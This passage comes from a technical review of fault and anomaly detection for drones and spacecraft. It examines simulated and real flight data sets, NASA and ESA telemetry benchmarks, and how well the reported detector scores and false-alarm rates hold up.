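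Drone researchers use two kinds of simulation. In software-in-the-loop (SIL) simulation, an ordinary computer runs the autopilot's real code together with a model of the aircraft. The model computes the drone's motion and the readings its sensors would give. The autopilot code turns those readings into motor commands and sends them back to the model. In hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) simulation, the autopilot code runs on the actual autopilot board, which exchanges the same signals with the computer. HIL therefore includes the board's timing and communication delays, but the sensors, propellers and air are still simulated.

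### RflyMAD

*RflyMAD* (Le, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a data set from the Reliable Flight Control Group (Rfly) at Beihang University, has 5,629 cases with 11 types of fault. Simulations produced 91% of the cases, and the rest come from real flights.

| Fault | SIL | HIL | Real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to four weakened motors | 921 | 921 | 231 |
| One to four damaged propellers | 435 | 435 | 0 |
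| Accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer, barometer or GPS | 640 | 640 | 100 |
| Sensor noise | 50 | 50 | 82 |
| Wind | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Lost load | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Low battery voltage | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| None | 200 | 200 | 84 |
| Total | 2,566 | 2,566 | 497 |

In the simulations, the fault begins while the drone is hovering, following waypoints, holding a commanded velocity, circling, accelerating or decelerating. The real flights cover all of these except deceleration. Le and colleagues flew three quadcopters, 200, 450 and 680 mm across, and took the simulator's weights and motor parameters from the 450 mm one.

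To weaken a motor, the program multiplies its throttle command by a factor between 0 and 1. The simulated motor approaches the speed set by this command with a short lag, and its thrust is proportional to the square of its speed. If speed is proportional to throttle, a factor of 0.9 cuts speed by 10% and thrust by 19%. The weakening can be sudden, gradual or intermittent. For a sensor fault, the program scales the reading or adds noise to it.

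The faults in the real flights were also produced by software. Le and colleagues modified the PX4 firmware to alter throttle commands and sensor readings in mid-air, while the motors and sensors worked normally. The logs therefore include the effects of real wind and sensor noise, but lack the extra vibration that a chipped blade or worn bearing would cause. The real flights also include fewer severe faults than the simulated ones because of the cost.

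Counting wind as a fault makes the data less suitable for outdoor flying. Wind is not a defect in the aircraft, and a detector that learns to raise an alarm for it may do so on many ordinary days.

### Training on simulation, testing on real flights

Le and colleagues tested whether simulated records can replace real ones. They used a small convolutional network to distinguish normal hovering from hovering with one motor at 85% of its thrust. Each sample held 12 values, covering velocity, angular velocity, acceleration and orientation along three axes. Half the samples contained the fault, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The test set had 140 real samples.

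| Training samples | Accuracy on real flights |
|---|---|
| 40 real | 45.7% |
| 400 SIL | 63% |
| 400 HIL | 55.9% |
| 400 SIL and 40 real | 96% |
| 400 HIL and 40 real | 95.8% |
| 400 SIL and 40 real, with AdaBN | 98.2% |
| 400 HIL and 40 real, with AdaBN | 99.1% |

AdaBN adapts a network to a new setting by recomputing its internal averages and variances on data from that setting. For the first row, Le and colleagues give 45.7% in their table but "about 60%" in their text.

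The networks trained only on simulation did little better than guessing. With 140 test samples, 55.9% is less than one and a half standard errors above 50%. Yet a network trained on SIL data reached 97% on HIL data, so it had learned the simulator's version of the fault well. Adding 40 real samples closed most of the gap. Le and colleagues estimate that simulation plus adaptation replaced about 40% of the real data, or 160 samples.

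That estimate may be too generous. Every network trained for 10 passes through its data, so the one with 40 real samples saw one-eleventh as many examples as the ones with 440, and longer training might have improved it. Le and colleagues also drew their samples at random, so samples from one flight could land in both the training and test sets. If the 231 real flights with motor faults were spread evenly over three drones, five flight conditions and one to four weak motors, only about four would fit this test, and all 300 faulty samples would have to come from those four.

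The test also put the simulated data at a disadvantage, because the simulated samples came from the simulator's record of the drone's true motion, while the real ones came from the flight log, which contains sensor noise and estimation errors. The simulator produces its own flight log with simulated sensor errors, and training on that log might have narrowed the gap.

The accuracies in the SIL rows probably come from simulated data that Rfly later corrected. Rfly corrected the hover data for motor faults in November 2024, but the journal version of the paper has the same accuracies as the preprint that Le and colleagues released a year earlier.

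Le and colleagues warn that a single motor fault in hover is an easy case. In Rfly's *Supplementary experiments to verify data support ability based on transfer learning*, the group repeated the test for eight faults, always with 40 real samples and AdaBN. The average accuracy was 89.7% with SIL data and 90.5% with HIL data. Accuracy was lowest for a magnetometer that read 5% too high, at 82% and 84% respectively. The autopilot combines the magnetometer with GPS and other sensors to find its heading, so this fault hardly affects how the drone moves, and the 12 input values do not include the magnetometer reading.

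A network trained on real data from one drone worked fairly well on other drones. It was trained on data from the 450 mm quadcopter with a motor at 80%. With AdaBN, it detected a motor at 90% with 96.5% accuracy on the 200 mm drone and 87.3% on the 680 mm one.

### The same detector in simulation and in the air

A detector that needs no training data can show how much simulated and real logs differ. Le and colleagues took the linear method that Keipour and colleagues had developed for the Pittsburgh aeroplane and ran it on 14 simulated and 14 real flights, with one to four weak motors.

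| Logs | Flights classified correctly | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | 12 of 14 | 0.13 s | 0.30 s |
| HIL | 9 of 14 | 0.11 s | 0.54 s |
| Real | 9 of 14 | 0.84 s | 1.25 s |

When one motor dropped to 90%, the method raised an alarm in SIL but not in HIL or on the real drone, although its score rose visibly in all three. Le and colleagues conclude that HIL is closer to real flight than SIL. Three flights out of 14 are weak evidence for that, and the networks trained on HIL data alone did worse on real flights than those trained on SIL data. The difference in delay is clearer, since detection took more than six times as long in the air as in either simulation. A delay measured in a simulator therefore does not reliably predict how much time a pilot would have.

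Detectors in other studies also scored lower outside the simulator. Park and colleagues' autoencoder did better on its simulated cyberattacks than on any ALFA fault. Sarker and colleagues cite two more cases. Sadhu and colleagues' detector, an autoencoder followed by a classifier, correctly identified 93–99% of faults in simulation and 85–88% in real flights of a small drone. The classifier in *Machine Learning for UAV Propeller Fault Detection* (2023), which was trained partly on flights with a simulated broken propeller, located the faulty rotor more than 99% of the time in simulation and 76.3% of the time in real indoor flights.

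### Adapting with healthy flights only

The 40 real samples in the RflyMAD test include faulty ones, so someone still has to fly an aircraft with the fault. Zhang and colleagues, who built on the simulator from that propeller study, avoided this by using real training data only from healthy flights. Their network was trained to identify which of a quadcopter's four propellers, if any, was broken.

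They made three changes to help the network work on real data. First, they chose the drone's angular accelerations and the squares of its four rotor speeds as inputs. These are related almost linearly, because a propeller's thrust is proportional to the square of its speed. If one propeller loses 15% of its thrust at any given speed, the controller has to raise the square of that rotor's speed by about 18% to keep the drone level. A healthy drone with such a difference between opposite rotors would start to roll. The damaged drone stays level, so the mismatch between its rotor speeds and its angular acceleration reveals the broken propeller. The inputs used the commanded rotor speeds because the drone did not measure the actual ones.

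An off-centre battery or a slightly weak motor produces the same mismatch on a healthy drone. Their second change therefore put the real drone's imbalance into the simulator. They measured how fast each motor turned in steady flight and simulated any motor that had to spin faster than the first as a weaker motor.

The third was domain adaptation, which penalized the network during training for any difference between its internal features for simulated and real healthy flights. This assumes that simulation differs from reality in a similar way for healthy and broken propellers, so that aligning the healthy flights also aligns the flights with broken propellers.

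Zhang and colleagues tested the network on real indoor flights, about two minutes for each of the five conditions. Its accuracy was 73% with conventional inputs, such as roll and pitch angles, compared with 20% for guessing. The new inputs raised accuracy to 80%, and domain adaptation raised it to 96%. All three versions were trained on the adjusted simulator, so the comparison does not show how much the measured imbalance helped.

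This is stronger evidence of transfer than the RflyMAD test, because the network's training data included no real flights with a broken propeller, so it could not have learned their quirks. But it covers only one drone, flown indoors, and Zhang and colleagues name windy outdoor flights as the next step.

### The hexacopter study

Sarker and colleagues' 2026 framework for vertical take-off aircraft uses simulated and real flights but does not test transfer between them. Their simulated six-rotor drone climbed 2 metres, flew 5 metres forward and descended, in 200 scenarios with random breakage of up to 10% of the blade radius on each rotor. They cut each 30-second flight into one-second windows starting every 0.01 seconds. This gave 580,200 windows, each sharing 99 of its 100 time steps with the next. A convolutional network estimated the breakage on each rotor, mostly to within one percentage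 point.

Sarker and colleagues then trained a new network from scratch on a real hexacopter, with 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the blade tips cut off, one rotor at a time. The accuracies of 99% per rotor and 96% for all six together come from this second network. Outdoor flights in calm wind are a more realistic test than a simulator, but they assigned overlapping ten-second windows to the training and test sets at random. As a result, many test windows had near-copies in the training set.

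The network was also tested only on the five damage levels it had trained on. Sarker and colleagues recommend testing it on unseen damage, such as 30% breakage. An easier check would be to leave all flights with 10% damage out of training and see whether the network estimates 10% for them.

### Detectors that stayed in the simulator

Mowla, Asadi and Sohel (2025), in *Real-time fault detection in multirotor UAVs using lightweight deep learning*, trained and tested two networks on 114,230 simulated samples. The simulated faults reduced the performance of one or two motors by 5–40% during take-off, hover, navigation or descent. One network, which combines convolutions with an LSTM and has only 19,600 parameters, identified the faulty motor every time and classified severity with 96.8% precision. The other, an LSTM autoencoder, took 6 milliseconds per step. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025),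 in *Construction and evaluation method of unmanned aerial vehicle faults simulation dataset*, tested three deep networks on faults they simulated themselves and report precisions of 82% to 92%.

Good scores like these show that each fault leaves a pattern in simulation that a network can recognise. This is useful to know before risking a drone, because a fault that leaves no pattern in clean simulated data is unlikely to leave one in a noisy log. But a fault that leaves a recognisable pattern in simulation may not leave one in a real log, as the RflyMAD networks showed.

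Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, present RADD, a system that combines 44 rules with five unsupervised methods. It raises an alarm if a rule is broken or most of the methods detect an anomaly. In tests on ArduPilot in the Gazebo simulator, RADD detected 93.84% of anomalies across six types of fault and did better than an LSTM forecaster. In a small exercise rating how well the anomalies could be understood, RADD's explanations scored 6.6 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the raw data.

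Most of RADD's rules are ranges that an algorithm extracted from the logs, and some require GPS or barometer values to stay constant for a whole mission. In ArduPilot's simulator, the number of visible satellites can stay at 10 until the GPS fails. On a real flight, the number fluctuates and air pressure drifts with the weather, so RADD would need new ranges from real logs. Tan and colleagues used real DJI drones only to set a 2-second limit on the delay between a command and the drone's response.

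Simulation also lets researchers measure whether an alarm saves the aircraft, a test that would destroy many real drones. *MAVFI* (2021) describes an experiment in which a single bit was flipped in the software for perception, planning or control, and a recovery routine took over after an alarm. With an autoencoder as the detector, between 84.7% and 100% of flights succeeded, depending on the environment. A simpler detector that ignored correlations between variables reached 83.0% to 99.3%. With 300 flights in each of the four environments, the number of successful flights never differed by more than five between the two detectors. The flipped bits also made some successful flights take longer, by 63–93% in the worst case in each environment. The recovery routine removed 58–73% of that added time with the autoencoder and 49–64% with the simpler detector.

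### Learning the simulator from records

Researchers can train a network to generate the data instead of writing equations. *Generative Learning for Simulation of Vehicle Faults* (2024) describes such a system for vehicles in general. DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a probability distribution instead of a single value, learns from past sensor readings and recorded faults. An attention-based forecaster and a variational autoencoder then generate future sensor readings. A classifier uses the forecasts to predict whether a fault will occur in the period, and a regression model estimates when.

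A system like this can pick up noise and wear that engineers would not think to put into equations. But it needs records of faults to learn from, which drone researchers lack, and it has little basis for generating a fault that is not in those records. The experiment did not involve aircraft.

### False alarms

A detector trained only on normal flights needs simulated faults only for testing, since healthy flights are easy to record. Its false-alarm rate depends on those healthy flights, and simulated ones are a poor substitute for real ones because they contain only the disturbances that someone programmed. RADD's false-positive rate in simulation was 2.33%. If that applies to each time step, a check once a second would produce about 84 false alarms an hour. Tan and colleagues suggest raising an alarm only when a minimum share of the time steps in a window is anomalous, which would reduce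 false alarms but lengthen the detection delay.

RflyMAD's 84 real flights without a fault are also too short in total to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms. If they average 107 seconds, like the 14 real flights in the linear detector's test, they add up to two and a half hours. A detector that raised no false alarms in that time could still have a true rate of about one an hour.

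## Faults that arose on their own in drones, a rover and a satellite

UAV-SEAD contains over 52 hours of real flight, about 20 times as much as RflyMAD has without faults, and none of its anomalies were caused on purpose. Kabaoglu and Sariel collected its 1,396 PX4 logs with six quadcopter designs that differ in weight, propeller size and sensors. Most flights were in warehouses, sports halls and hangars, and a few were outdoors. Some were made during the aircraft's development, so the logs contain software errors as well as hardware problems.

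GPS works poorly indoors, so nearly all the flights used another source of position. Usually a camera or laser scanner fed a SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) program, which maps the surroundings and locates the drone on the map. This external position data covers about 51.5 hours, and GPS data only 4.6.

Kabaoglu and Sariel sort the anomalies into four classes:

| Class | Typical causes | Flights | Flight time | Time marked as anomalous |
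|---|---|---|---|---|
| External position | Lost visual tracking, poor light, software errors | 197 | 5 h 12 min | 77 min |
| Global position | GPS glitches, reflected signals, interference | 41 | 1 h 41 min | 36 min |
| Altitude | Pressure changes, distance sensor above water or glass | 78 | 2 h 41 min | 26 min |
| Mechanical and electrical | Vibration, loose parts, off-centre load, weak battery | 47 | 2 h 13 min | 13 min |
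| Uncategorised | Unclear | 141 | 3 h 13 min | – |
| None found | – | 900 | 38 h 24 min | – |

A few flights appear in more than one row. The marked stretches add up to about two and a half hours, or 4.8% of the flight time. Kabaoglu and Sariel describe the 900 normal flights as 71.91% of the total, but that figure is the share of flight time, and normal flights make up 64% of the flights by number.

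The external position class makes up half of the anomalous time in UAV-SEAD. In one example, the estimated position drifted sideways and then jumped back to zero while the drone's roll and pitch hardly changed. Kabaoglu and Sariel suspect a badly tuned Kalman filter, so there may have been no broken component. A good score on UAV-SEAD is therefore mainly evidence that a detector can find navigation errors on indoor quadcopters, and much weaker evidence that it can find stuck rudders or failing engines.

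### Labelling a fault that nobody triggered

With a natural fault, unlike those in ALFA, someone has to decide afterwards that something went wrong, when it started and what it was.

Kabaoglu and Sariel had no independent record of their drones' true positions. Tracking cameras can supply one in a small room but not in a warehouse, and any onboard sensor might be the faulty one. Experts therefore compared plots of position from every source with the thrust, the motor outputs and the pilot's commands, and marked the periods when these could not all be right. In one flight, the thrust rose and fell abruptly and the distance sensor showed the drone moving up and down, but the estimated height stayed flat. The Kalman filter had wrongly rejected the distance readings as outliers.

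This method finds only anomalies that a person can notice in the plots, so a fault that the controller hides completely is labelled as normal flight. The 141 uncategorised flights look abnormal but have no marked stretches. Wei and colleagues used 1,389 of the 1,396 logs, so their study includes nearly all of these flights. They count 7.2% of the windows as anomalous, but the marked stretches and the uncategorised flights together make up about 11% of the flight time, so most of the uncategorised time must count as normal. If a detector correctly raises an alarm there, it is scored as a false alarm.

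*RESAM* (Al Islam, Ma and colleagues, 2022) took its labels from the ArduPilot user forum, where drone pilots post logs of flights that went wrong and ask for a diagnosis. The researchers read each discussion, including the disagreements, took the final solution as correct after weighing the contributor's expertise, and marked the start and end of the anomaly in the log. They skipped posts that lacked a clear diagnosis, so the hardest cases are missing.

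In one of the forum discussions, a pilot did not dare to start the motors because of warnings about poor GPS precision, conflicting altitudes and an unhealthy gyroscope. Experienced users traced all of the warnings to the power supply. A detector would have been right to raise an alarm on the gyroscope channel, but a label that named the gyroscope as the fault would have been wrong.

Spacecraft operators' formal incident reports are not enough on their own to label anomalies, according to *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024). The European Space Agency's (ESA's) reports usually give approximate times and name only a few of the affected channels, and operators often don't report well-known anomalies at all. The researchers therefore searched the whole record again with several detection algorithms, and worked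 with the engineers who operate the satellites to label what they found. This makes the labels more complete, but it probably also favours the kinds of anomaly that such algorithms detect.

ESA's engineers label a satellite reset a rare nominal event if the ground commanded it and an anomaly if the satellite reset by itself. Even perfectly recorded telemetry may look the same in both cases, and then only the list of commands distinguishes them. One of the two ESA missions in the benchmark has 613 rare nominal events and 31 anomalies, so a detector that ignores commands could raise about 20 false alarms for each anomaly it detects.

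### Boosted trees on simple statistics

Wei and colleagues made the fullest comparison of detectors on UAV-SEAD. Their own detector, AeroTSBoost, does not process the 87 channels step by step. It reduces each channel in a 9.6-second window to 18 numbers:

- the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range
- the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles
- the first value, the last value and the difference between them
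- the mean and standard deviation of the changes from one step to the next, and the mean and maximum size of those changes
- the lag-one autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before it

In an invented example, the estimated height rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.6 metres during one window and flips between 2.0 and 2.6 at every step in another. Both windows have the same mean, range, first value and last value. But the average step size is 0.006 metres in the first and 0.6 in the second, and the autocorrelation is close to 1 in the first and close to −1 in the second. One of the 18 numbers is redundant, because the mean change per step always equals the last value minus the first, divided by 95.

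With 87 channels, each window becomes a list of 1,566 numbers. From these lists, LightGBM builds decision trees, which sort windows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the range of one channel exceeds some value. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects part of the remaining error. Wei and colleagues allowed up to 1,600 trees and stopped earlier if 80 new trees in a row brought no improvement on validation data. They also gave the rare anomalous windows more weight, so that labeling every window normal would not score well.

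They divided the data in three ways:

- In the chronological split, roughly the first 70% of each flight is for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. The average flight lasts two and a quarter minutes, so its test part is about 20 seconds long.
- The purged split is the same, except that it drops all windows within 10.8 seconds of a boundary between the parts.
- The held-out-log split keeps whole flights apart, so every test window comes from a flight that the detector did not train on.

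The table shows the AUPRC, averaged over five runs with different random seeds:

| Detector | Fault labels in training | Chronological | Purged | Held-out logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AeroTSBoost | Yes | 0.752 | 0.607 | 0.639 |
| Boosted trees on means and similar statistics only | Yes | 0.748 | 0.578 | 0.629 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.694 | 0.548 | 0.612 |
| Linear classifier | Yes | 0.275 | 0.183 | 0.241 |
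| Isolation Forest | No | 0.248 | 0.158 | 0.210 |
| CATCH | No | 0.243 | 0.147 | 0.212 |
| LSTM autoencoder | No | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.220 |
| PCA | No | 0.210 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| GCAD | No | 0.177 | 0.111 | 0.183 |

The chance score on the chronological split is 0.106, the share of test windows that are anomalous. It differs on the other splits because, for example, purging reduces the number of anomalous test windows from 3,602 to 1,248. A detector's scores in different columns therefore have different baselines.

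AeroTSBoost trained on windows with fault labels and the autoencoder did not, so the table compares training with and without labels as much as it compares two kinds of model. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that deep models are weak in general. They attribute the gap to a mismatch of goals, since an autoencoder learns to copy its input and the test measures how well it finds labelled events. They also note that many operators have incomplete labels, late labels or none, and that most of the study's evidence comes from one data set.

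The linear classifier used the labels and the same 1,566 numbers as AeroTSBoost, but did only slightly better than the detectors without labels. Isolation Forest, which uses trees but no labels, did no better than the autoencoder. The large gain came only from combining labels with a model that can relate channels in nonlinear ways. The comparison does not show whether trees are better than neural networks when both have labels, because none of its neural networks had them.

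Most of the 18 statistics matter little. Boosted trees that used only simple summaries such as the mean scored an AUPRC of 0.748 on the chronological split, within 0.004 of the full method. Wei and colleagues conclude that the step-to-step statistics add useful evidence, because AUPRC fell to 0.732 without them. But the version with only simple summaries also lacks those statistics and scored higher, so these results are weak evidence for the value of any one group of statistics.

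Control and actuator channels accounted for 34% of the gain in the tree model, the estimator's internal channels for 17%, and position and velocity for 15%. Park and colleagues' autoencoder leaves out the actuator channels, so it would have lacked the most useful group on these flights.

Even the best scores are far below what an operator needs. On held-out flights, AeroTSBoost reached an event-level F1 of only 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the LSTM autoencoder, even with thresholds tuned on the test labels.

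### Results by class of anomaly

The overall score depends mostly on one class. External position anomalies supply 47% of the anomalous test windows in the chronological split, and AeroTSBoost detects them much better than the others:

| Class | Events, chronological | AUPRC, chronological | Events, held-out logs (average) | AUPRC, held-out logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External position | 100 | 0.775 | 29 | 0.660 |
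| Global position | 26 | 0.338 | 10 | 0.258 |
| Mechanical and electrical | 30 | 0.211 | 6 | 0.409 |
| Altitude | 45 | 0.184 | 15 | 0.101 |

Random guessing would also score a lower AUPRC here, because each class makes up only 2% to 5% of the test windows. An AUPRC of 0.184 for altitude is about ten times better than guessing, but it would still mean many false alarms for each real one at any useful recall.

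The held-out results rest on very few events. The score for mechanical and electrical anomalies comes from about six events per run, and the score for global position had a standard deviation of 0.21 between runs, almost as large as the score itself. This is too little evidence to tell whether any class is easier to detect on new flights. Still, a single figure for "anomalies" hides large differences between classes, and the mechanical faults an operator might worry about most are among the rarest in the data.

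### The same method on ALFA

Wei and colleagues also ran AeroTSBoost on 46 ALFA flights, leaving out the one without ground truth. They kept the settings but retrained the trees, so this tests whether the method works on a second aircraft, not whether a trained detector transfers. The flights have 443 channels, which gives 7,974 numbers per window. On held-out flights, AeroTSBoost reached an AUPRC of 0.926, compared with 0.884 for the random forest, 0.455 for the linear classifier, 0.263 for Isolation Forest and 0.220 for PCA. Chance is about 0.18.

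Wei and colleagues did not test an autoencoder on ALFA, so the run does not help compare trees with autoencoders. The gap between 0.926 on ALFA and 0.639 on UAV-SEAD is also hard to interpret, because the chance score is higher on ALFA and its faults are more abrupt. Scoring by event instead put the random forest ahead, at 0.84 against 0.77 for AeroTSBoost. Both figures varied by about 0.11 between runs.

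### Logs from a user forum

Al Islam and colleagues trained their detector on logs from their own flights and tested it on other people's logs from the forum. For training, they had 670 ArduPilot logs from 23 aircraft, kept 350 after filtering and drew from these at random for each type of problem. Most detectors in this field are trained and tested on the same aircraft, so a test on other people's aircraft is rare.

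One study used a separate LSTM autoencoder for each of three problems and gave each one only a few channels. One autoencoder used vibration along three axes, and another used the difference between desired and actual roll, pitch and yaw. The compass detector used throttle and magnetic field strength, because a strong motor current can disturb a compass. The threshold for each was the largest reconstruction error on the training logs.

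The baselines were simple threshold rules. ArduPilot's documentation suggests an alarm when vibration exceeds 30 m/s² or when the correlation between throttle and magnetic field exceeds 30%. It gives no limit for roll, pitch and yaw, so the researchers tried 5°, 10° and 15° and kept 10° because it was the most accurate.

Almost all the printed precision, recall and accuracy figures correspond to whole numbers of logs, so the number of logs each detector got right can be calculated. There were 46 test logs for vibration and attitude and 20 for the compass.

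| Signal | Logs with the anomaly | Autoencoder: detected, false alarms | Rule: detected, false alarms | Autoencoder F1 | Rule F1 | Autoencoder AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, x axis | 13 | 13, 6 | 2, 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.919 |
| Vibration, y axis | 14 | 14, 9 | 5, 0 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.906 |
| Vibration, z axis | 19 | 18, 3 | 15, 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.958 |
| Roll | 15 | 13, 3 | 7, 2 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.928 |
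| Pitch | 12 | 9, 1 | 5, 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.866 |
| Yaw | 8 | 5, 1 | 7, 8 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.817 |
| Compass | 10 | 10, 4 | 8, 7 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.750 |

The autoencoders had a higher F1 than the rule on every signal. The difference was smallest for vertical vibration, where the documented limit works well. For vibration along the other two axes, the rule missed most of the faulty logs but raised almost no false alarms, which suggests that 30 m/s² is too high for those axes.

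The autoencoders learned what was normal from dozens of healthy logs, while the vibration and compass rules used one number from a manual. A fairer comparison would have included a limit taken from the same logs, such as the highest vibration in the training data, but Al Islam and colleagues did not test one. The experiment therefore shows that a threshold fitted to data beats a generic one, but not how much the neural network contributed.

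The compass results need particular caution because the researchers report training on 38 normal logs, but their table of logs lists only 30 normal ones and 8 with compass interference. If all 38 went into training, the autoencoder learned to copy some of the interference it was supposed to detect, which could help explain the lowest AUROC in the table.

False alarms would also be frequent in service. The compass detector raised one on 4 of 10 healthy logs, and the y-axis detector on 9 of 32. Some of those nine flights may have had bad vibration on another axis, which a maintainer would want to know about. These rates would be unacceptable for an alarm during flight, though a few false alarms hardly matter to a pilot checking a log after a crash.

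### Curiosity and SMAP

Spacecraft have more channels than drones, and their operators monitor them for years. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for the Mars rover Curiosity and for SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture on Earth.

The detector uses a separate LSTM for each telemetry channel to predict the next value from the previous 250 and from a record of which parts of the spacecraft were sending or receiving commands. The commands matter because a temperature rise after a heater command is normal. Using separate networks lets engineers see which channel caused an alarm, but the networks cannot detect a broken relation between two channels.

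The detector smooths the prediction errors, because a forecaster often makes a brief large error when a signal changes abruptly for a good reason. It then chooses a threshold for each batch of data without using labels. The candidates are μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent errors and z runs from 2.5 to 10. The detector picks the candidate that maximises

(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (a + s²)

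where Δμ and Δσ are the drops in the mean and standard deviation after removing every error above the threshold, a is the number of errors removed and s is the number of separate stretches they form. A good threshold thus removes a few extreme errors that account for much of the spread. The s² term penalises a threshold that scatters alarms all over the record.

Pruning then removes weak alarms. The detector lists the peak error of each stretch above the threshold, from highest to lowest, and adds the highest error below the threshold. In an example by Hundman and colleagues, the values are 0.01396, 0.01072 and 0.00994, and a drop of at least 10% between neighboring values keeps all the peaks before it as anomalies. The first drop is 23%, so the highest peak remains an anomaly. The second is 7%, so the detector reclassifies the middle peak as normal.

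To label the data, the researchers read the operators' reports of unexpected events, checked that each anomaly was visible in the telemetry and marked its time range by hand. When several anomalies looked very similar, they kept only one. This left 105 anomalies in 82 channels, from 47 reports. They trained each network on about two days of data and tested it on the five days around the anomaly. An alarm counted as correct if it overlapped a marked range.

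| Data | Anomalies | Precision | Recall | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | 69 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 59 | 10 |
| Curiosity | 36 | 92.6% | 69.4% | 25 | 2 |
| Both | 105 | 87.5% | 80.0% | 84 | 12 |
| Both, without pruning | 105 | 48.9% | 84.8% | 89 | 93 |

The last two columns follow from the percentages. Pruning removed 81 false alarms but also five real anomalies. Hundman and colleagues also report an F0.5 of 0.71 for the combined result, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. However, the precision and recall in the table imply an F0.5 of 0.86.

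The detector found 90% of the anomalies that a simple limit could have caught and 69% of those that depend on context. It missed more on Curiosity than on SMAP, which follows a routine. Curiosity's work varies from day to day and includes activities that were not in the two days of training data.

The study compares several ways of setting the threshold. An alternative threshold that assumed normally distributed errors reached the same precision with a recall of 67%. The study did not compare the LSTM with a simpler way of predicting the signal, so the results do not show that a neural network was necessary. Later researchers have also criticised the data.

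### False alarms in the control room

Engineers who operate SMAP began a pilot of the system in October 2017. It monitored over 700 channels in near real time and was retrained every three days. It detected several anomalies that the engineers confirmed, but Hundman and colleagues name false alarms as a major obstacle to making it central to the engineers' work. The engineers already had procedures that worked and were reluctant to change them, and even a couple of fruitless investigations could discourage them from using it.

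The SMAP test produced 10 false alarms over 429,735 one-minute values, equivalent to about 298 days of data from a single channel. At that rate, 700 channels would produce about 23 false alarms a day. The true figure could be lower, because channels that never had an anomaly may be quieter. Hundman and colleagues nonetheless call their precision overly optimistic, because every channel in the experiment had an anomaly within its five days and healthy channels were left out.

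To reduce false alarms, they set a minimum alarm score for any channel that raised alarms too often, based on its earlier alarms or on which ones engineers had marked as false. This adds a little human labelling after the detector goes into service, but it is less work than labelling years of data in advance. The minimum score can also hide a real but mild anomaly on a channel with a history of false alarms.

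### The European satellites

Kotowski and colleagues' benchmark is much larger than the NASA data. It has over 700 million data points from each of two satellites, which ESA has anonymised. Mission 1 covers 14 years and has 58 channels for detectors to monitor. Mission 2 covers three and a half years and has 47. The first half of each record is for training and the second for testing.

The researchers ranked what matters to ESA's engineers. Avoiding false alarms and detecting that an anomaly exists come first, followed by identifying the affected subsystem and channels. Early detection ranks lower because controllers on the ground usually have time to respond. There is much less time when a drone loses its engine, so a detector that scores well on this benchmark might still be too slow for an aircraft.

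The main score is an F0.5 computed by event. The researchers multiply precision by the share of normal time in which the detector raised no alarm. Without this correction, counting any overlap as a detection would give a perfect score to an alarm that never stops, because it forms one event that overlaps every anomaly.

They adapted NASA's detector and a VAE to these data and ran them along with simpler methods. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues published new results in September 2026, in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*. The table gives the corrected F0.5 on all monitored channels:

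| Detector | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, adapted (Kotowski and colleagues) | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Limit at five standard deviations (Kotowski and colleagues) | 0.003 | 0.241 |
| NASA's detector, adapted (Kotowski and colleagues) | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| LSTM autoencoder on Mission 1, clustering on Mission 2 (Alcarria and colleagues) | 0.700 | 0.698 |

NASA's detector did well on six selected channels from Mission 1, with a precision of 0.999, a recall of 0.42 and an F0.5 of 0.786. On all channels, its recall rose to 0.87 but its precision fell to 0.05. Each extra channel can raise false alarms, and Kotowski and colleagues found that false detections also spread between connected channels. On Mission 2, the fixed limit outperformed both neural networks, partly because many events there are large, sudden changes.

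Alcarria and colleagues train on one month and test on the next, then move forward a month and repeat. Their autoencoder for Mission 1 is small enough to run without a graphics processor. It compresses each window of 64 readings, taken 30 seconds apart, into 16 numbers and reconstructs the window from them. To set the alarm threshold, they use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. They fit a curve to the highest 2% of anomaly scores and set the threshold at the value the curve predicts 1% of scores will exceed. The threshold can move by at most 5% from one month to the next, which limits the effect of a single unusual month. They merge alarms less than six hours apart.

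On Mission 1, the autoencoder did much better than an earlier system that also trained without labels, which had scored 0.424 on a fixed split. It still missed about six in ten events. On Mission 2, the autoencoder scored well below the earlier system's 0.882. It also had an alarm on during 20% of the normal time, or almost five hours a day.

Alcarria and colleagues made some choices that an operator could not have made at the start of a mission. They analysed the complete records, including the months they later used for testing, before choosing an autoencoder for one satellite and clustering for the other. Single generic detectors had performed poorly in preliminary experiments. They say the analysis did not affect thresholds or other settings, and suggest that a new mission could start with a generic detector and choose a model later. They also used the labels when resampling the data,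 copying a value from inside each short event so that the event would not disappear between two readings. This makes the test slightly easier than detection on live telemetry.

Detectors trained on labels also do well on Mission 1, though their scores are hard to compare. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an F0.5 of 0.781 for a graph attention network on all channels, compared with 0.065 for the better of its two methods without labels. The paper describes all its scores as event-based, but the network's printed accuracy of 0.977 is impossible under the paper's formula for events, which gives about 0.56 for the network's precision and recall. The scores for detectors trained on labels probably count time steps or windows. Another of the paper's networks has the same five scores on Mission 1 and on part of Mission 2, which looks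 like a copying error.

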